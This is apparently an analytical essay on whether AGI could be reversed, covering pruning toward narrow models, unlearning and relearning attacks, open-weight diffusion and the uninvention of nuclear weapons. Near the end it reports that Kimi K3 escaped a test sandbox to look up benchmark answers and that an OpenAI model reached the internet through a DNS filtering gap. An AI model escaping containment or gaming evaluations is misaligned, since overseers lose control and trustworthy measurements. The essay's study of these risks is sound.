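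In the test problem, a network must find the parity of a list of digits, meaning whether the list contains an odd or even number of ones. A small version has four digits, each 0 or 1, and two switches. With only switch A on, the network must give the parity of the first two digits. With only switch B on, it must give the parity of the last two, and with both on, the parity of all four. If the digits are 1, 0, 1, 1, the answer is odd for A, even for B, and odd for both together, because there are three ones in total. The network is given only the digits, the switch settings and the right answers, so it has to learn which positions matter. Learning the simple tasks helps with the combined one because the parities of the two pairs determine the parity of all four digits. In this example, an odd number plus an even number is odd.

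The actual experiment had 64 digits and four switches. Each switch was linked to four positions, so the combined task was to find the parity of 16 digits. This is extremely hard to learn directly because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

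Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the combined task, typically within the first 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the combined task alone all failed to learn it within 2 billion examples, even though every example was of that task, compared with a fifth in the mix. The successful networks had two layers of neurons between input and output. With one layer, only 19 of 40 succeeded, and they learned more slowly. The deeper networks probably did better because they work out the four short parities in one layer and combine them in the next.

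If real skills resemble this one, developers would have to build a broad system first and narrow it afterwards. However, Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and most real tasks give some reward for a partial solution. For example, a half-trained model that reads scans already does better than chance. Michaud and colleagues also point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad range of text.

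### Cutting one skill out of a network

A strong skill may exist only inside a general network. To test whether such a skill could be extracted, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then tried to keep the combined task of one family and remove that of the other. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the errors on the wanted task, and then deleted neurons, starting with those that mattered least. Performance on the wanted task soon fell too, but 1,000 steps of further training could restore it. That is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so some of the original mechanism must have survived. However, a little further training often partly restored performance on the unwanted task.

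This happens because ordinary training rewards right answers regardless of which neurons produce them, so some neurons end up serving both families. Pruning has to keep these neurons to protect the wanted task, which also leaves fragments of the unwanted one. How much the two overlapped depended on the network's random starting weights, and in some networks pruning separated them cleanly.

In these toy networks, a change to the training fixed the problem. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the wanted task alone, with an added penalty known as the group lasso. Training then had to minimise

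error on the wanted task + λ × (sum over all neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the sum, and a neuron whose weights are all zero adds nothing. Without the square root, the penalty would fade as a neuron's weights got small, and useless neurons would linger at a low level. With it, the pressure stays constant, so training pushes a useless neuron all the way to zero. Neurons that serve the wanted task survive because they reduce the errors by more than they add to the penalty. Those that serve only the unwanted task have no such protection. After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues could not recover the unwanted task, however few neurons they deleted.

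They next tried pictures of handwritten digits, where the narrow job was to recognise only the even ones. Pruning a general network gave better results than distilling it or training a small network from scratch. Only pruning, which started from a network with 2,400 neurons, could consistently reach 97% accuracy with fewer than 25.

The results were less clear for a real language model. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to keep its ability to predict Python code. Pruning followed by recovery training on Python again needed less data than distillation or training a new model from scratch, but in the end it hardly mattered which parts they deleted. In one comparison, they removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. Removing the parts least relevant to Python gave better results at first. But after about 5,400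 steps of recovery training, that model's error was about 1.3, the same as the original's, and a model that had lost random parts had an error of 1.301.

Michaud and colleagues take this to mean that there is no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that their method could find. If every ability is spread over the whole network, a random half contains about as much Python as a carefully chosen half, and recovery training can rebuild the rest from either. The scoring method may also partly explain the result. To save time, they estimated the importance of each part instead of switching it off and measuring the effect. When they checked some of the estimates against direct measurements, those for neurons agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.80), but those for channels hardly agreed (0.05). The targeted deletions of channels may therefore have been close to random.

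A more serious gap, which the paper acknowledges, is that the tests on digits and on Llama measured only the wanted skill. Nobody checked whether the pruned Llama could still write a letter or answer questions about history, so it may have become a smaller general model rather than a narrow one. The paper also concedes that a more sophisticated pruning method might have done better.

In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) measured the effect on both the skills removed and the skills kept, though they mostly aimed to remove coding and keep everything else, which is the opposite of narrowing. In OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming than programming was from general text. This suggests that narrowing works best when the wanted skill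 has little in common with the unwanted ones.

### A bundle of skills or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end with two possibilities. A model may seem general because it has learned a huge number of separate circuits, each for one kind of task. Developers could then in principle move only the circuits for one job into a small model. Alternatively, the model's intelligence may come from "a single unified algorithm" that it applies to everything. In that case, it could be hard to create narrow systems as strong as general ones.

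If the bundle account is right, premise 2 is wrong about narrowing. There would be no single part to remove, but engineers could still eliminate the system's generality by keeping the circuits for reading scans and discarding all the others.

If there is one algorithm, the owner has much worse options. Removing the algorithm would leave a narrow system that is bad at its job, while keeping it would leave a strong system that can still learn other jobs. This is close to Ruthenis's objection that a narrowed AGI would be of little use for real intellectual work. The problem gives owners a good reason to refuse narrowing but does not make it impossible, so it supports practical rather than strict irreversibility.

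Even then, the difficulty would not apply to every job. A general system could write an ordinary program, or label a million scans to train a small network, and the result would be narrow, like the chess programs that human programmers wrote. This should work well for jobs whose problems resemble one another, but badly for research, where the next problem may need an idea that nobody has had.

Some work published in 2026 supports the bundle account. Han and colleagues tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in the domains of language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They paired each problem with a nearly identical one that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 with 86 + 16, to estimate which neurons were responsible for the difference. They then took the most important 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activity with that from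 the paired problem, and tested the model on a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5% when they were not. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) similarly found that five models used largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic, although it used only one method to find the circuits.

These experiments show that damaging a few neurons affects only one domain. A narrowed system would have to keep working in one domain after losing most of the others. A domain can depend on a few neurons without being able to work on those neurons alone.

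*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the rest could be removed. Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five smaller models and deleted whole components, such as blocks of neurons, that one task relied on. This harmed other tasks nearly as much as the task itself, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points by one method of choosing components and 5.4 by another. In one Llama model, all six tasks shared 17 components. When they deleted individual neurons instead, the difference was 27 to 29 points, which agrees with Han and colleagues. But the important neurons varied from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of those that mattered for a typical example, so a developer would find it hard to list the neurons that a task needs.

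Both accounts may well be partly right, with specialised neurons that depend on machinery shared by nearly every task. The results of Merullo and colleagues fit this view, since arithmetic and stored facts suffered far more than reasoning did. If models work this way, developers could strip many specialities from a general model, but whichever one they kept would need the shared machinery, and it is unclear how much generality would remain as a result. Li and Subramani suggest that reusable parts may help explain how models learn from a prompt. Their experiments, like those of Han and colleagues, tested fixed skills such as sums and grammar, so they might not have revealed a single algorithm for learning new skills that exists alongside separate circuits for old ones.

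### Building narrow systems from the start

Developers might avoid the extraction problem by separating skills during training. Wang, Bhagia and Min did this in *EMO* (2026) with a mixture of experts. This kind of network contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. Ordinarily, the experts specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation, so every subject needs nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues restricted all the words in a document to the same limited pool of experts. Groups of experts then specialised in subjects such as health or politics, although nobody had labelled the documents by subject.

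The network had 128 experts. Keeping only the 32 most relevant to a subject lowered its score on that subject by about 1 percentage point, whereas an ordinary network lost about 10. With 16 experts, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. The complete network performed about as well as an ordinary one. This is good evidence that developers can build a strong general system that divides into usable parts. It is weaker evidence that such a system can be made narrow, because the scores measure how well each part does in its own subject, not how much ability it has lost in others.

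In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) attached removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp to a core that is always active. In models of up to 5 billion weights, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations. But the core learns from general text and code, so every combination is still a general language model, with gaps in its knowledge where modules are off. The researchers also warn that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap.

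Even if developers leave unwanted subjects out of the training data, a model can partly work out what is missing. Marosi and Antal trained chess models on games without checks, then tested them on the first check of new games. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the player's actual reply first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models whose training games included checks. However, the models trained without checks were clearly worse at telling which replies were legal.

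In a related experiment, the chess models were still trained on positions with checks, but not on how to answer them. When Marosi and Antal later supplied that training, the models learned the real rule quickly, but an artificial rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as many examples. Their speed therefore came largely from related knowledge of chess, not from a general ability to learn. Leaving gaps in a system's broad training evidently does not make it narrow. Training it on only one subject is more reliable, where that works.

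Some writers expect this to be the better method anyway. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a specialised system can improve more because it does not use capacity on unrelated tasks. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* offers a bet that 1,000 different narrow networks would outperform one AGI with the same data and computing power, and predicts that people will prove they can build AGI and then not bother with it. So far, however, people who want a model for one domain typically take a general model and train it further, as Michaud and colleagues note.

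The best-known plan for a world of narrow systems comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposed that many specialised services could together do everything people want from an AGI. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services as needed. None would have to be a general agent with long-term goals of its own. Michaud and colleagues cite the proposal when they suggest that narrow AI may be safer, since a system needs a wide range of skills to act independently in the world.

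Drexler's model would make some reversals easier. A hospital that regretted its scan reader could drop it and keep the translator, whereas a hospital that used one general system for both would have to restrict the system or give up both. But the general learning capacity would remain in the services that develop other services. These could presumably build an AGI if asked, and a program that passed work between enough services might behave much like one. The parity experiment also suggests that some strong skills may emerge only from broad training. If so, developers would need general models to produce some of the narrow services, and they would probably keep those models to produce the next ones.

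## Whether abilities that are removed stay removed

Owners who cannot make a whole system narrow might instead remove one ability they regret, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses. According to the second half of premise 2, the removal would not last, because a system that can learn nearly anything can relearn whatever its developers removed.

The premise that removed abilities return has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that an ability could return if somebody taught it to the system again, which is true of a general learner almost by definition. The strong version is that the ability will return easily, perhaps without anyone intending it. Only the strong version gives much support to the claim that creating AGI is irreversible, and whether it holds depends on how thoroughly the ability was removed and who can train or instruct the system afterwards.

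### Three routes back

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use an example about animals. A model knows what a cat is, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Its developers then remove the concept of a tiger perfectly. Tigers could still come back in three ways:

1. Further training: somebody trains the model on text about tigers.
2. The prompt: a user writes that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model reasons from that description.
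3. Inference: nobody mentions tigers, but the model combines "cat", "big" and "striped" while working on something else.

To block the inference, the developers would also have to remove the model's knowledge of stripes, which would make it worse at answering questions about zebras. The same problem is more serious when a model should help with school chemistry but not with making bombs.

### How unlearning works and how researchers measure its depth

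Unlearning starts with two collections of text, one that the model should forget and one that it should still handle well. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's errors on the first collection. Since this also damages other skills, many methods add a penalty for getting worse on the second. Other methods scramble the network's internal activity whenever it processes the unwanted subject.

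Gradient ascent moves a model's weights along a new path instead of reversing the original training, and it leaves most of the underlying knowledge intact, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026). The survey distinguishes three depths of removal. In the first, the model only stops giving certain answers. In the second, the internal traces of the knowledge get weaker. In the third, true forgetting, the model becomes equivalent to one retrained from the start without the material. None of the methods in the survey, which covers work up to mid-2026, achieves true forgetting.

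A model that has lost a fact gets the same test score as one that still stores it but doesn't give it in its answers. Researchers therefore measure relearning, the return of a removed ability after a little further training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that Deeb and Roger devised in 2024. Researchers divide the unwanted facts into two groups that are as unrelated as possible and make the model unlearn both. Then they retrain it on one group, which contains 80% of the facts, and test it on the other. If the model can again answer questions about the second group, it had never lost those facts, because the retraining did not include them.

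### Recovery within 100 steps

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, November 2026) presents a method called LOCUS and unusually clear measurements of relearning. LOCUS first looks for the parts of a network that matter for the unwanted ability. It swaps the internal activity produced by a hazardous question with that produced by a similar but harmless one, and checks how the answers change. Within those parts, it weakens the patterns of activity that distinguish the two kinds of question, while sparing patterns the model needs for other work. Finally, it trains the model to do worse on the unwanted subject, changing only about 1% of the weights in the selected parts.

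Das and Roy tested Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model scored 64.8%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. After applying unlearning to the model, they trained it on 100 held-back examples from the same subject.

| Training steps after unlearning | Gradient ascent | LOCUS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 37.8% |
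| 10 | 52.4% | 40.1% |
| 25 | 61.0% | 44.5% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 58.4% |

After removal by gradient ascent, the model regained 85% of its lost points within 25 steps of retraining and nearly all of them within 100. After removal by LOCUS, it regained 25% within 25 steps and 76% within 100. It took 50 steps to reach roughly the score it had reached in 10 after gradient ascent, about five times as long. LOCUS also preserved more of the model's general performance, 95.8% compared with 87.4%. But 100 steps is very little training, so a fivefold delay would not stop anyone who wanted the ability back. Das and Roy describe the recovery as delayed rather than prevented.

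The scores may also overstate how much biology came back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public version of this test. If that trick also works on Das and Roy's questions, a model could learn it from 100 examples without recovering any biology, which could explain the whole rise to 44.5% under LOCUS. The later scores of 58.4% and 64.5% are too high for the trick alone, so some knowledge probably returned.

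### Why relearning is easy and how to make it harder

Two 2026 papers independently explain why unlearned knowledge comes back so quickly. At each layer, a network represents a piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers. Some combinations of these numbers vary a lot between texts, and others vary only slightly. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) found in *RepSelect* that the combinations that vary most in text about hazardous biology represent broad things, such as the subject of viruses or common English words. More specific facts are in the combinations that vary least, which Xiao and colleagues call minor components.

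Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the broad combinations. This damages the model's other work, because other subjects use them too, and it barely touches the specific facts. Further training on almost any text about the subject then repairs the broad combinations, and the facts become usable again. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this:

share of the change that relearning reverses ≈ 1 − e<sup>−cvT</sup>

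Here v is how much the combination varies, T is the number of training steps, and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 95% of the change to a broad combination, cvT is about 3. For a combination that varies a hundredth as much, cvT is 0.03, so relearning has reversed only 3% of the change. Unlearning should therefore last longer if it targets the minor components.

Xiao and colleagues began with a model that scored 57.6% on questions about cyberattacks. A plain unlearning method reduced this to 27.3%, but relearning brought it back to 55.8%. Targeting the minor components made little difference by itself, and the score after relearning was still 52.0%. An earlier technique by Sondej and Yang, which removes the broad combinations from each update to the weights, held the score after relearning to 37.2%. Combining the two methods gave a score of 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after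 relearning. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 65.1% to 64.7%.

RepSelect extends Sondej and Yang's technique. Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five kinds of unwanted material, and measured how much lower the probability of the unwanted answers remained after relearning. In all 15 combinations, the reduction was at least 4 times as large as with the best of five older methods, and in one it was about 40 times as large. These ratios are so high partly because the experiment stopped each method once it had slightly disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text, and by then some of the older methods had removed almost nothing. But the results for biology are impressive in absolute terms too. In one model, the probability of the right answer was 1.7% after unlearning and at most 3.3% during relearning. An attack designed against RepSelect recovered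 less than ordinary relearning did.

RepSelect was less effective against bad habits than against facts. For abusive answers about animals, it produced a lasting reduction of about 13% in the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, so a particular 50-token answer becomes roughly a thousand times less likely (0.87<sup>50</sup> is about 0.001). But an abusive answer can be phrased in a great many ways, so the chance that the model gives any abusive answer may have fallen much less.

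Both papers leave important questions open. The largest model in either paper's results had about 16 billion weights, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model of 2026, has 2.8 trillion. In the formula, the share that relearning reverses approaches 100% as the number of steps grows, although Xiao and colleagues argue separately that relearning could not reliably rebuild the minor components even then. The retraining also deliberately excludes the facts used in the tests. A low score afterwards therefore means that old knowledge did not revive, but the model might still learn the same facts from a text that stated them.

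### Leaving the material out of training

Developers can avoid shallow removal by leaving the unwanted material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Before training some of the models, they removed documents about potentially dangerous biology. An automatic search flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, and in some versions they then used a small language model to pick out the flagged documents that were really a problem. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models' other abilities did not measurably decline.

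The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on about 300 million tokens of the material that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The models showed substantial resistance to relearning it throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on a forbidden subject.

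This is the best evidence so far that a language model can durably lack an ability. But 300 million tokens is only about a two-thousandth of the original training text, so the experiment doesn't show much about what a well-funded group could do. Filtering also can't change a system that already exists. Its owner would have to train a new system on the filtered text and delete the old one.

### Information in the prompt

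Shumailov and colleagues argue that even perfect unlearning would fail, because a user could describe the missing concept to the model. A model that had perfectly unlearned tigers, for example, would be equivalent to one that had never encountered them, and it could still reason about tigers once somebody explained them. The paper contains no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues tested the argument a year later. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the questions to the filtered models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary, which supports the argument.

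O'Brien and colleagues later partly solved this by adding circuit breaking to the filtered models, which then failed to answer correctly even when given the summary. But none of the defences in the study, including this one, held when someone could both retrain the model and supply the summary. RepSelect doesn't solve the problem either. After five sample questions with answers, the treated model answered 0.1% of biology questions correctly, compared with 51.7% for the original. However, the samples came from a separate set of questions, so they might have revived old knowledge but did not supply the missing facts.

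A more practical reply is that a user who can paste in the dangerous information already has it. O'Brien and colleagues say that a model with a search tool probably adds little in such cases, because people could search themselves. This is convincing when a single fact is dangerous, but much less so when the danger comes from combining many harmless facts, which a capable model may do far better than the user.

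### A skill that grew back from coding

The hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, is a current example of the inference route. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed its models getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had tried to teach them hacking. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later trial-and-error stage of training. Because it planned to publish the weights, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

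Moonshot's own test gives a model three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in real software. A version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement since K3.

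The likely reason is that hacking is largely made up of other skills. Anyone who can read a large program, understand exactly what it does and find its mistakes needs to learn little more to exploit them, and Moonshot had good reasons to keep teaching those skills. Specialised biology, by contrast, includes many facts that a model cannot work out from anything else. The comparison with O'Brien and colleagues is inexact because Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro may also have relied on security material that K3 had learned earlier.

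Ruthenis's example of an ability that an AGI would regain is deceit, which is probably closer to hacking than to biology in this respect. A system that understands what people believe, and what they would do if they believed something else, has nearly everything it needs to lie. None of these unlearning experiments tests whether a model would rediscover deceit, so the best-known argument for premise 2 remains untested, although the hacking result makes it more plausible.

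### Shallow removal or a good learner

An ability may return quickly because the removal was shallow or because the system is a good learner. Better methods can fix shallow removal but cannot do much about a good learner, which would soon acquire the ability even if it had never had it.

Researchers can tell these apart by comparing an unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge. The filtered models, which roughly fit that second description, resisted 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, whereas models of similar size that had been through ordinary unlearning recovered in 100 steps or fewer. The experiments used different models and tests, but the gap is large enough to make it fairly clear that the unlearned models recovered quickly because most of the knowledge was still there. The ease of relearning is therefore mainly evidence of poor removal methods, and the work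 on minor components suggests that developers can improve them.

However, this reassurance may not extend to AGI. The filtered models were small and learned slowly. Marosi and Antal's chess models learned a missing rule much faster when it fitted what they already knew, and a general system would know something related to almost any topic. Even after a perfect removal, it might regain the ability just by reading a textbook, which the owner's software could place in its prompt. Developers could prevent this by also removing the capacity to learn from the prompt, but that would narrow the system, with all the difficulties that involves.

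### Who would supply the training

A removed ability does not come back by itself. A model with frozen weights learns nothing permanent, and a model that never receives the missing information can regain only what it can infer. If only one company holds the weights, it can refuse to retrain the model on the unwanted subject and can block prompts and answers about that subject, which is roughly what Shumailov and colleagues recommend. These filters make mistakes, but the company can keep improving them. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model and run it without the filters.

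The owner might also restore an ability by accident. Companies regularly train their models further for new products, and Xiao and colleagues note that even harmless training on unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. A hospital that adapted a model to its own records could restore knowledge the developer had suppressed, and nobody would notice without testing for it.

Finally, the system might find the information on its own. Constantin reports that in August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online to improve its score. It was not trying to recover a removed ability, but a system that behaved the same way could find whatever its developers had removed, if the material was online and useful for the task. An owner who wanted to keep an ability out of a general system would therefore have to control what the system could read and retest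 it after every update, for as long as it ran.

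## Whether all copies and the know-how could be lost

Premise 3 is that destroying one AGI leaves other copies and the know-how to build more. Few people dispute this, but copies and know-how disappear in very different ways. A copy is a file, which its owner can erase quickly if they know where it is. Know-how exists partly in documents and partly in people, and it fades over decades if nobody practises it.

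### A model that one company holds

A company that has the only copies of a model can stop it, and OpenAI had to do something like this in 2026. On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. According to the headline, the company's kill switch did not work as intended. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

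OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the controls now in place. Frontier models train without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

That is fast compared with the time it takes to copy a large model. For example, sending the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 11 minutes, so a thief would get only about 5% of the file in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and by then the copying might have gone unnoticed for an hour. Many data centres also have much faster connections.

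Halting a model leaves its weights on disk, so the company can restart it. OpenAI resumed work after 11 days. To withdraw a model completely, the company would also have to erase the checkpoints, the backups and any copies on rented machines. This is tedious but not difficult, as long as the company has kept good records and nobody has stolen a copy.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that has published its model's weights can take the file off its own website and change the licence for future users, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's disks. It would have to rely on the people who hold those copies to delete them.

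Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. That fits on one large hard drive, which uses no power and sends no signals when unplugged. Running the model takes far more fast memory than an ordinary computer has, so a government that controlled the large data centres could stop most people from using such a model. But it could never be sure that every stored copy was gone, and withdrawal, as defined earlier, requires both.

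People may also discover that a model is dangerous only after its weights are published. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. A developer that learns something like this about weights it has already released can warn people but cannot take the model back.

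Open-weight models matter even when the model to be withdrawn is closed, because they tend to catch up with closed models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI, using its own index of capabilities, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculates that the lag shrank from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

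These figures probably make open-weight models look slightly better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions, but 8–10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks are probably more reliable.

Even a lag of 10 months would leave little time. If we count GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as AGI, and the lag is similar to past ones, weights of comparable ability will be public between December 2026 and the summer of 2027. Deleting Astra after that would remove one product but leave the capability available to anyone with enough chips. However, the lag depends on companies continuing to publish their best models. A few developers produce nearly all the strongest published models, so a small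 number of decisions or laws could end the practice, though they would not affect models already published.

### The case that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Even if every copy were gone, people would still know how to build another. The usual comparison is with nuclear weapons, which many people think cannot be uninvented because physicists will always know how they work. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi dispute this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argue that equations and diagrams are not enough to make a bomb. A designer also needs tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pass on by working together and never fully write down. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* uses the example of cycling. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and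 nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions.

Written knowledge survives anything short of social catastrophe if there are enough copies of it, but tacit knowledge is lost when the people who have it die without training successors. If all design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for about two generations, a government that wanted them would still have the documents but would have to work out the tacit knowledge again. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore use "uninvented" to mean that rebuilding the bomb could become nearly as hard as inventing it was, though not impossible.

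MacKenzie and Spinardi set out their evidence most fully in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. It begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where the physics was largely settled before work started. The physicist Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller not to bother going there, saying the rest would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

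Most of the extra work was engineering. The team assumed at first that they could buy a suitable gun from the military to fire one piece of uranium into another, but no existing gun was fast, small and light enough. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for a gun design to work. Instead, they had to crush a ball of plutonium with explosives that went off almost simultaneously on every side. Nobody had ever needed to cast explosives so precisely, and it took a great many attempts to do it without cracks or bubbles.

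Later designers had much better theory and enormous computer programs, yet they still relied on judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories, who said their programs captured at best 95% of the relevant physics and sometimes only half. They considered a prediction within 25% of the measured yield pretty good. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write a secret textbook of everything a designer should know, but gave up. In the late 1980s, the United States had only about fifty to seventy good designers.

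These people had a reason to stress their own importance, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. The history of other countries' programmes is therefore better evidence.

| Country | Start | First explosion | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description of the American bomb, from a spy |
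| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known bomb design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and plant designs, but no detailed bomb design |

All the later atomic bomb programmes took longer than the American one, including the two that set out to copy it. The Soviet team had a description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on its core. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and recalled that his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

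Britain also had more than twenty people who had been at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and they wrote a manual from memory. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly, and they had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape. The bomb they tested in 1952 differed considerably from the one they had meant to copy.

Buying equipment did not solve the problem either. Iraq's well-funded programme acquired furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs from Western companies, but it began in the mid-1970s and still had no bomb by the Gulf War of 1991. A shortage of skilled people was one reason, although an Israeli air raid had also destroyed the reactor that might have supplied its plutonium.

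### How far the nuclear argument goes

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon, so the dates don't show how long the design took. The countries also differed in urgency and funding. Tacit knowledge seems to have mattered less for the step from atomic to hydrogen bombs, which most of the later countries took faster than the United States had.

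They also give three reasons why the bomb, if lost, would be easier to make a second time. Everyone would know that it was possible, which governments in 1940 did not know. Related industries, such as nuclear power and the manufacture of armour-piercing explosives, would preserve some of the relevant skills. A group that only wanted a crude weapon might also find a much simpler way to build one. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once proposed a design that used kitchenware and could be assembled by hand. Teller and others did not believe it would work, and as far as anyone knows nobody has tried it.

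Events since 1995 give the argument some support. The United States, the richest nuclear power, largely lost the skill of testing nuclear weapons in less than thirty years, despite trying to keep it. Its last test was in 1992. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes its efforts to stay ready. A 1993 presidential order required the government to be able to conduct a test within 24 to 36 months, and staff at the Nevada site held exercises and kept a list of retired people to call on. But in 2021 a detailed study from Johns Hopkins University concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. The study cited John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of the Los Alamos laboratory, who said that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

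The United States did not lose the weapons themselves, however. Ritchie summarises a 2012 reassessment of the question by Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and the sociologist Christopher Henke. They found that when testing ended, the laboratories invested heavily in simulation and in experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Sims and Henke call this "sociotechnical repair", and it included new machines, new routines for deciding whether a warhead was sound, and a new public case for the laboratories' existence. On this account, knowledge needs constant upkeep, and an organisation with enough money can replace some of what it loses with knowledge of a different kind.

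MacKenzie and Spinardi worried that knowledge could die out by accident as designers retired, but the American experience suggests that a government can preserve the skills it values most, though not all of them. Uninvention would therefore require the people with those skills, and whoever pays them, to let them lapse.

### How much of the skill of making AI is tacit

AI differs from the bomb mainly in what people can copy. Fuchs passed on a description, and the Soviet Union needed four years and a new industry to turn it into a weapon. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, and can run it with suitable chips and some skill with the software, without knowing how to train it. So as long as one copy survives, forgetting how to train an AGI would only prevent people from making a different one.

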